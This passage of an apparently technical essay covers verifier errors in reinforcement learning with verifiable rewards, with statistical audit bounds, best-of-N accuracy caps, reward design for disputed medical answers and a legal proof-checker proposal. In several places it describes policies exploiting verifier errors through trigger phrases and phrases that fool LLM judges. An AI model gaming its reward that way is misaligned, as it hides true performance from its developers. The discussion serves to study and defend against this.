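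Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 60%. An expert checks 300 responses from the final policy and finds no wrong acceptances, then checks 300 from the starting policy and finds no wrong rejections. Each type of error therefore makes up less than 1% of that policy's responses, with 95% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, and if they do, the true gain is at least 20 − 1 − 1 = 18 points. The expert can tighten the limits slightly by checking 300 accepted responses from the final policy and 300 rejected ones from the starting policy instead. Each group makes up 60% of its policy's responses, so a limit of 1% within the group becomes 0.6% of all responses.

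The sample has to be random and the responses independent. A checker's failures on several responses to the same question tend to be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula for the effective number of judges, those eight responses are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. An audit of 304 responses to 38 questions would then count as roughly 65 independent cases, and finding no errors would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 4.5% instead of 1%. Checking one response to each of 300 questions is better.

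The expert's mistakes widen the bound, however large the sample. If she misjudges up to a share $e$ of the responses, every mistake might be her approval of a response that was wrongly accepted, so the limit on $W$ becomes $3/n + e$. If each HealthBench criterion has one right verdict, the physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate implies an average error rate of at least 11%. If the expert misjudges 11% of responses, both limits in the example rise from 1% to 12%, and the guaranteed gain falls from 18 points to −4, so even an audit that found nothing wrong could not rule out that training had made the policy worse.

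A more specific assumption about the expert gives a much tighter bound. If she catches at least 80% of the verifier's wrong acceptances and finds none in an audit of 300 acceptances, the true share of acceptances that are wrong is at most 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%. But the assumption fails if she shares the verifier's misconceptions.

Measuring J takes more labels than checking that errors are rare. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the estimate is within a fraction $\delta$ of the true J, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the developer has at least

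$$m = \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

correct responses and as many incorrect ones. They had 747 of each, which guarantees J to within 0.108 at 95% confidence. For their two math verifiers that is an error of up to 23.5% and 18.4%. The guarantee has to hold for any error rates, so it is cautious. An ordinary 95% interval for the first verifier would be about ±0.045. In both cases the number of labels grows with 1/J², so the weakest verifiers are the most expensive to measure.

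### How far training can spread an error

An audit describes one policy, and a developer may want to know how bad things could become before the next audit. A limit follows from how far the policy has moved. For any set of responses, such as the incorrect ones that the verifier accepts, the probability can change by at most the total variation distance between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance by the KL divergence:

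$$q \;\le\; q_0 + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

Here $q_0$ and $q$ are the shares of such responses before and after training. If $q_0$ is 5% and the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), then $q$ is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

At 2 nats the square root is 1, and the inequality allows any share at all. A sharper bound comes from looking only at whether a response belongs to the set. Sorting responses into two groups discards information, so it can't increase the divergence:

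$$q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the limit. The table shows both limits for a starting share of 5%.

| KL divergence from the starting policy | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Limit from the binary KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 38% |
| 1 | 76% | 56% |
| 2 | none | 82% |
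| 3 | none | none |

These limits are safe because they require almost no assumptions. They concern how often the policy writes certain responses, not how the verifier's error rates behave, so they hold for any algorithm and for errors that the policy exploits. The developer can also estimate the divergence without labels, by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before.

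These bounds are loose because they allow for the possibility that all of the movement during training spread the error. In the earlier example of an exploitable error, 20% of responses were correct, 4% contained a trigger, and training eliminated the other 76%, which is a divergence of ln(1/0.24), or 1.43 nats. The trigger's share rose from 4% to 17%, while the binary bound would have allowed 64%. Most of the movement made correct responses more common, and the bound can't take that into account.

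However, the worst case did occur when the verifier in that example also rejected a tenth of the correct responses. The best-rewarded policy then gave only responses with the trigger. Reaching that policy takes ln(1/0.04), or 3.2 nats, which is exactly where the bound stops ruling out a share of 100%.

Divergence also accumulates over a response. If each word adds an average of 0.01 nats, a 500-word response reaches 5 nats, far beyond the point where the bound stops limiting an error that starts at 5% of responses. Starting from a policy with fewer errors doesn't help much. If an audit limits the initial share to 1%, a divergence of 2 nats still allows it to rise to 58%. To guarantee a final share below 10% at 2 nats, the error would have to start below one response in 12 billion, which no audit could establish. The bound is most useful over short stretches of training. After a long stretch,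 it makes more sense to audit the new policy.

### A guarantee for a single update

The divergence bound ignores the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues use them to prove a lower limit on how much an update improves true accuracy. For one question, it reads

$$c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \frac{J}{\sigma}\,(c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}) \;-\; 2\left|\frac{J}{\sigma} - 1\right| \mathrm{TV}$$

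where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new policies. The first term on the right is the average advantage that the new policy's responses would earn, which the developer can estimate from rewards alone. The second term is a penalty for moving far. With many questions, the first term becomes an average and the penalty combines root mean squares.

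In the earlier example, the verifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the policy is right 20% of the time, and J/σ is 1.82. If an update raises accuracy to 25%, the first term is 0.091. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.082, so the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.9 points when the real gain is 5. If the update also changes how the policy words its answers and the distance is 0.10, the lower bound is −7.4 points.

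A developer who knew J could use the Rogan-Gladen correction to recover the true gain of 5 points. The theorem is more useful for analyzing the training method. Its right-hand side is zero when the policy doesn't change, so an update that maximizes it can't lower accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO doesn't maximize exactly this expression in practice.

Noise can help by shrinking the penalty. When a policy is right 99% of the time, the factor |J/σ − 1| in the penalty is 9.1 with a perfect verifier and 1.6 with the noisy one. But noise also weakens the first term. El Mansouri and colleagues note that current methods don't exploit the smaller penalty, because they keep the weight β fixed.

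The analysis assumes that errors depend only on the question and on whether the response is correct, and that J is positive. Under these assumptions, accuracy also stays above the starting model's at every step of idealized training. A wrong answer key breaks both assumptions.

### The cap on repeated sampling

Verifiers also choose among responses after training. A system can generate many answers to a question and return one that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that the returned answer is correct. If the system draws $N$ responses, picks one of the accepted ones at random, and fails if there are none, the chance is

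$$S_N = \mathrm{PPV}\times\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

where $p$ is the acceptance rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula assumes that responses to the same question are independent and that the verifier's error rates for that question are fixed. For the verifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a policy that is right 20% of the time, it gives:

| Responses drawn | At least one is correct | The returned one is correct |
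|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% |

Sampling more responses makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted response more likely to be correct. Real systems show a similar gap. Iyengar reports that, on competition math problems, Llama-3-8B found a correct answer in 98% of cases with enough attempts, while accuracy stayed near 43% when its most common answer was chosen.

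Asking the judge several times about each response can lower the cap. Suppose 30% of incorrect responses fool a judge 70% of the time and the rest never do, while every correct response passes 90% of the time. A single verdict accepts 21% of incorrect responses. A majority vote over many verdicts accepts 30%, because the responses that usually fool the judge now always pass. Acceptance of correct responses rises only from 90% to 100%, so for a policy that is right 20% of the time, the cap falls from 52% to 45%. Iyengar proves that extra verdicts lower the cap exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real LLM judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

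Many verifiers give a score, and the developer chooses how high it has to be. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, analyze these with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. A stricter threshold moves the verifier toward the origin, where it accepts almost nothing. As the threshold rises and the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches

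$$\frac{T'(0)\,c}{T'(0)\,c + (1-c)}$$

Here $c$ is the policy's accuracy on the question and $T'(0)$ is the slope of the curve at the origin, which is how many times more likely a correct response is than an incorrect one to get a top score. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, a slope of 2 caps accuracy at 33%, a slope of 10 at 71%, and a slope of 100 at 96%. If some threshold accepts correct responses and no incorrect ones, there is no cap. Returning the highest-scoring of $N$ responses leads to the same limit.

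The result applies to one question at a time and assumes the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this work to include the policy's coverage and measures how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable policy.

Dorner and colleagues also connect the cap to training. If the reward is 1 for responses above a threshold and 0 otherwise, then as the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero, the optimal policy becomes the starting policy restricted to accepted responses. Its accuracy then equals that of repeated sampling with the same threshold. The policy in the first trigger example ended this way, with 20 ÷ 24, or 83%, of its responses correct.

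The cap is compatible with "rate, not fate" because the two results assume different kinds of error. Dorner and colleagues assume that a response always gets the same score, so an incorrect response that passes once earns as much as a correct one. Errors that occur at random each time a response is scored average out over training, but not in repeated sampling, because a single mistaken pass is enough for the system to return a response.

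Dorner and colleagues say only that the cap "might" determine the limit in real training, so it is a warning rather than a proven bound. A model that shares parameters across questions may learn a general method and exceed the cap, or it may drift toward a trigger and fall below it.

Small experiments can't show where the cap is. With few attempts, accuracy depends on the verifier's behavior at lenient thresholds, while the cap depends on its behavior at the strictest ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy observed up to any fixed budget is consistent with a final accuracy of 0 or 100%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, as is usual, so that extra attempts never lower accuracy, the final value could be anything from the current accuracy to 100%. On one grade-school math problem, several verifiers performed almost identically when choosing among up to three responses but diverged with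 more.

A developer can instead audit the responses that pass the strictest threshold. If an expert checks 300 of them, drawn at random from different questions, and finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such responses are correct, assuming the expert makes no mistakes. If only one response in a hundred passes, the developer must generate about 30,000 to collect those 300.

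## Designing rewards for questions experts dispute

When experts disagree about a question, a developer still has to decide which responses to reward. Every way of deciding removes some verifier errors and adds others.

### Combining several opinions into one reference

Epidemiologists who lack a good reference test often combine several imperfect ones. A composite reference standard applies a fixed rule to the results, such as counting a patient as ill if any test is positive. Epidemiologists hope the combination will be more accurate than any one test, as Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) explain in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

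The any-positive rule finds patients that a single test would miss, but it also includes every test's false positives. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the tests' errors are independent.

| Tests combined | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

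A second test helps, but five tests together are worse than one. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* makes the same point and adds that the new test can then appear better or worse than it is. A verifier that accepts a response whenever any of several judges does would have the same weakness. Taking the majority of three judges would give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, but only if the judges err independently. The nine-model panel described earlier was worth only about two independent votes.

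*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which comparing a new test with a composite of two tests, A and B, gives a less accurate result than comparing it with test A alone. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. Test A misses half of all cases but never raises a false alarm, so a comparison with test A alone gives the correct 80%. A comparison with the composite gives 52.5%, because the composite counts as cases the many healthy patients that test B flags. But if the new test tends to find the same patients as test A, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96% against test A alone and only to 53.2% against the composite.

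A panel of experts can also decide each case. The main risk is incorporation bias: if the experts see the new test's result, it can influence the diagnosis used to judge that test. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage between the middle ear and the throat, withheld the results of all but one of the new tests from its six experts. It also split the experts into two panels and had both assess the same 20 patients to measure how often the panels agreed. An RLVR developer could likewise collect the experts' answers before they see the policy's responses, and give some questions to two panels.

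Panels also lose information when they have to answer yes or no. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* demonstrates this with simulated panels. For example, if each of 100 patients is 70% likely to be ill and the panel calls them all ill, about 30 labels are wrong, and a perfect test would appear to miss those patients. Recording the experts' probabilities avoids this, but the developer still has to turn them into a reward.

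### Accepting more than one answer

An answer key could list both 470 and 1,200 mg of morphine as equivalent to the patient's 100 mg of methadone a day. The verifier would then stop rejecting responses that follow the guideline the key had previously left out. But it would also accept 1,200 when the user works under the current guideline, which gives 470. Naming the guideline in the question is safer, because the verifier can then check whether the model applied the right one.

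A list of accepted answers works better when two answers are defensible for the same patient and user. But both earn the same reward, so the policy may learn to give whichever is easier, and it isn't rewarded for mentioning the other. A developer who wants the model to explain the disagreement has to reward the explanation.

There is little evidence on how much such lists help. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree, a method that replaces the verifier's verdict with the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. Adding equivalent answers improved it only slightly. But equivalent answers express the same answer in different ways, so the result may not apply to answers that conflict.

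### Rewarding in proportion to agreement

Suppose ten oncologists consider a case, and seven recommend treatment A and three treatment B. A majority-label reward gives 1 for A and 0 for B. A proportional reward gives 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the policy recommends A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, its expected rewards are

$$R_{\text{majority}} = p, \qquad R_{\text{proportional}} = 0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

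Both rewards are highest when $p$ is 1, so a policy that maximizes either one always recommends A. A policy that matched the experts by recommending A 70% of the time would earn an average proportional reward of 0.58, while one that always recommended A would earn 0.70.

With standard GRPO, the two rewards even produce the same update if a group contains only A and B, because normalization cancels the difference. They differ when some responses recommend a treatment C that no expert supports. In a group with four As, two Bs and two Cs, the advantages are:

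| Response | Majority label | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +0.93 |
| B | −1.00 | −0.42 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.44 |

Under the majority label, the minority's choice scores the same as a treatment nobody would give. The proportional reward corrects this, and it still trains the policy to prefer B when a group contains only Bs and Cs. But it also gives B some reward even when the three oncologists who chose it are mistaken.

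A penalty for moving away from the starting model can keep some B responses in the policy. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for A and B, and the penalty's weight β is 0.25, the earlier formula for GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives A a final share of 98% with the majority label and 83% with the proportional reward. But lowering β to 0.1 raises the share with the proportional reward to 98%, so the final share depends on the strength of the penalty as well as the experts' opinions.

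To teach a model how opinion is divided, a developer can ask it to estimate the share of experts who prefer A. The reward could be 1 minus the squared difference between that estimate and the vote of a randomly chosen expert, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B. If 70% of experts prefer A, an estimate of 70% earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 100% earns 0.70. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because the honest estimate earns the most on average.

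These rewards require enough experts to measure the split. If seven out of ten oncologists prefer A, the 95% interval for the share of all oncologists who prefer A runs from about 40% to 89%, so A may not be the majority view. HealthBench usually has two physicians per judgment, so the measured share can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

The closest experimental evidence comes from training without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a tool-based verifier to weight the policy's votes for each answer. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier approved were correct, but weighting by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected did worse than using no verifier. This supports using weak evidence to weight answers rather than discard them, although the votes came from a model and the questions had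 right answers.

### Credit for abstaining

Some disputes arise because the question can't be answered. Ye and colleagues give a model credit for abstaining only when the reference answer is "unknown", which was the case for 7.4% of their new test labels and 5.7% of their training labels. They call this credit a safety guardrail, but also want models to abstain as little as possible on ordinary cases.

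The rule does not reward caution about questions that are hard but answerable. Suppose a policy's best calculation has a 30% chance of matching the reference answer, and there is a 10% chance that the reference answer is "unknown". The policy's expected reward is higher if it gives the number, even though the number is probably wrong.

A fixed credit for every abstention, say 0.3, would make abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 30%. But it could also stop the policy from learning, because a policy that starts out right 20% of the time earns more by abstaining on every question than by answering. One solution is to introduce the credit only after accuracy has passed 30%.

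Wrong "unknown" labels are another risk, because they penalize a correct calculation, and a vote among runs of one model may not catch them.

### Scoring a cancer treatment plan

Treatment decisions often have several defensible answers, but parts of the decision can still be checked. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco to build a reward on this idea. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, starts with a one-line summary of the patient and has five turns to request facts from the record and recommend a first treatment.

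A judge, GPT-5.2, then compares the whole exchange with the plan and reasoning that the patient's oncologist recorded. It gives 0 to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning from the evidence. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for a formatting error and 0.4 for failing to make a recommendation.

Scoring the process reduces the credit for a lucky guess, but the reference is still one doctor's decision. The judge's instructions treat FOLFOX and CAPOX, two chemotherapy combinations, as clinically equivalent, but only an exact match with the recorded treatment can earn all 5 points. If the doctor chose one, a model that recommends the other loses at least 0.067 of the reward.

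The table shows average rewards on 142 patients held out from training, and on a subset of 34 whose cases four oncologists also worked through under the same rules. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalizes each part of the reward separately before adding them.

| | 142 patients | 34 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.339 | not given |
| Llama trained with GRPO | 0.571 | 0.537 |
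| Llama trained with GDPO | 0.609 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 0.544 |
| Oncologists | not tested | 0.573 |

Training clearly taught the policy to earn this reward, but its lead over GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence of better medical judgment than it seems. GPT-5.2 made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts, compared with 1% for the GDPO policy. The penalty for missing recommendations accounts for about two-thirds of the 0.096 gap. Those attempts should also have scored 0 for treatment choice. If they did, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.3 out of 5 for treatment choice when it made a recommendation, and the GDPO policy averaged about 3.5. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on information gathering and reasoning.

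The comparison with oncologists is even harder to interpret. The difference of 0.027 is less than half the score lost by choosing an equivalent treatment. The oncologists averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for matching their colleagues' treatments, while the GDPO policy averaged 3.4. The oncologists may have made worse choices, or the policy may have learned the habits of the doctors who wrote the reference plans. Three doctors wrote the plans for 103 of the 142 test patients. Chen and colleagues call the comparison suggestive and don't claim that the policy performs at a clinician's level.

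GPT-5.2 also extracted the reference plans from the doctors' notes and built the patient records, so its misreadings could affect both those plans and the judging. Each configuration had only one training run, and the reward in the GRPO run collapsed late in training. The reported scores come from checkpoints chosen using separate validation patients.

Scoring against a recorded decision may still be better than using no reference. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained on rubrics written without them.

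### What a proof can certify about the law

For legal questions, *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes replacing the judge with a formal proof checker. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a programming language based on Catala, which is designed for legal rules. A small program called the kernel would then check that the translation is well formed, has no gaps or conflicts, and satisfies stated constraints. The model would earn full marks if its program passed these checks and a set of test cases, partial credit if it was well formed but failed some checks, and nothing if it was not well formed.

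German deadline rules show what the kernel can establish. Suppose a letter arrives on January 31, 2027 and starts a one-month period. February has no 31st, so the period ends on February 28. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, March 1. If a program is written correctly, the kernel can prove that its result follows from the rules for every possible starting date.

But a program that left out the weekend rule would give February 28 and could still pass the kernel. Heydari and Leowald list two constraints for this example: the deadline can't fall before the triggering event, and it can't fall before the date calculated without the weekend rule. February 28 satisfies both. A test case with a Sunday deadline would catch the omission, but someone has to write that test and get its answer right.

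| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the deadline follow from the program and the dates entered? | The kernel |
| Does the program state the law correctly? | Test cases and lawyers |
| Did the letter arrive on January 31? | Evidence |
| Is an activity "economic in nature"? | Legal judgment |

The last question comes from a five-factor test of whether the US Congress may regulate an activity. The kernel can check that an argument addresses all five factors in a valid order, but a language model would decide each factor. Heydari and Leowald argue that less is left to judgment as courts decide more cases. For instance, after the Supreme Court ruled on marijuana grown for personal medical use, later courts had to treat that activity as economic. Deciding whether a new case is similar enough to an earlier one can still require judgment, and Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the encoded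 facts would have to be detailed enough to settle this.

The paper calls the kernel a "perfect reward signal", which is accurate only for the first row of the table. It acknowledges the second problem, which it calls the specification gap, and proposes to narrow it with worked examples from legal commentaries, automatically generated tests, and a layout that prints each program beside the statute for lawyers to review. These measures bring back the reference answers that the kernel was supposed to replace. Because the policy writes the program, it could also learn to write programs that pass incomplete tests without stating the law correctly.

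The proposal has not been tested in training, but a comparable method has been tested on math problems. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes a model's most common answer to a problem and rewards it only if the proof checker Lean verifies it. Models trained this way were as accurate on a single attempt as models trained on correct answers. However, Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, so nearly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Legal texts are probably harder to translate faithfully than math problems.

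### How often an accurate check is needed

A developer who can't use an accurate verifier on every response could use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where the flawed verifier made training plateau, one accurate update in every ten was enough to prevent the plateau, though progress was still delayed. Where it made training collapse, one in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one in two.

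Even with the accurate checks, the policy usually kept the habit that triggered the error, but it also learned to solve the problem. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so the policy learned only from the accurate checks.

Using human experts for this would be expensive. The experiment ran for 500 updates of 256 responses each, so making one update in ten accurate would require checking 12,800 responses, and making one in two accurate would require checking 64,000. At a minute per response, that is about 213 or 1,067 hours of work. Physicians' verdicts would also be less reliable than an arithmetic check. A developer could use only questions on which several experts agree, but then the accurate updates would not train the policy directly on the disputed ones.

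Targeting which answers to check may reduce the number that need checking. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-label training in which obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

The alternative is a better verifier for every response. When the existing verifier is already a decent rule-based checker, the reported gains are modest:

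| Change | Gain | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck rejected answers with a small model (TinyV) | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% |
| Use a much more accurate trained verifier (xVerify) | 0.8 points | not given |
| Apply rules first, then a model | 2.3 points | 25.7% |

Replacing a weak model-based verifier can matter much more. In the programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was at the start, while those with 92% or more improved it. These thresholds come from one study and may not apply generally.

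Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### What a training report should disclose

Readers can judge these design choices only if developers describe them. Medical researchers have long had guidance on this, including STARD, a guideline for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies, and QUADAS, a tool for assessing their quality. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* recommends stating whether the reference test is imperfect and how the study deals with its limitations. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, recommend what to report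 about panels. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of verification bias, which can arise when a study evaluates a test only on patients whose disease status it has confirmed.

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for RLVR that covers the verifier and the training run more thoroughly than the experts behind the reference answers. Adding the medical practices gives a fuller list:

| Subject | What to disclose |
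|---|---|
| Reference answers | Who wrote them, how many experts answered each question, what they saw, how often they agreed and how the developer combined their answers |
| Disputed or unanswerable questions | How many there were, and whether the developer removed them, accepted several answers or credited abstention |
| Verifier | Version, instructions and settings, and whether a different grader produced the final scores |
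| Verifier errors | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training |
| Audit | How the developer chose the responses to check, and what happened to those the experts couldn't decide |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, and the variation between runs |
| Comparisons | More than one model family, training with random and format-only rewards, and results for separate groups of questions |

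The colon cancer study meets several of these standards. Chen and colleagues publish the judge's full instructions, compare three model families and say that they ran each configuration once. They don't report how often the judge's scores agree with oncologists' scores, or how often a second oncologist would have chosen the recorded treatment. Without those figures, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better treatment plans.
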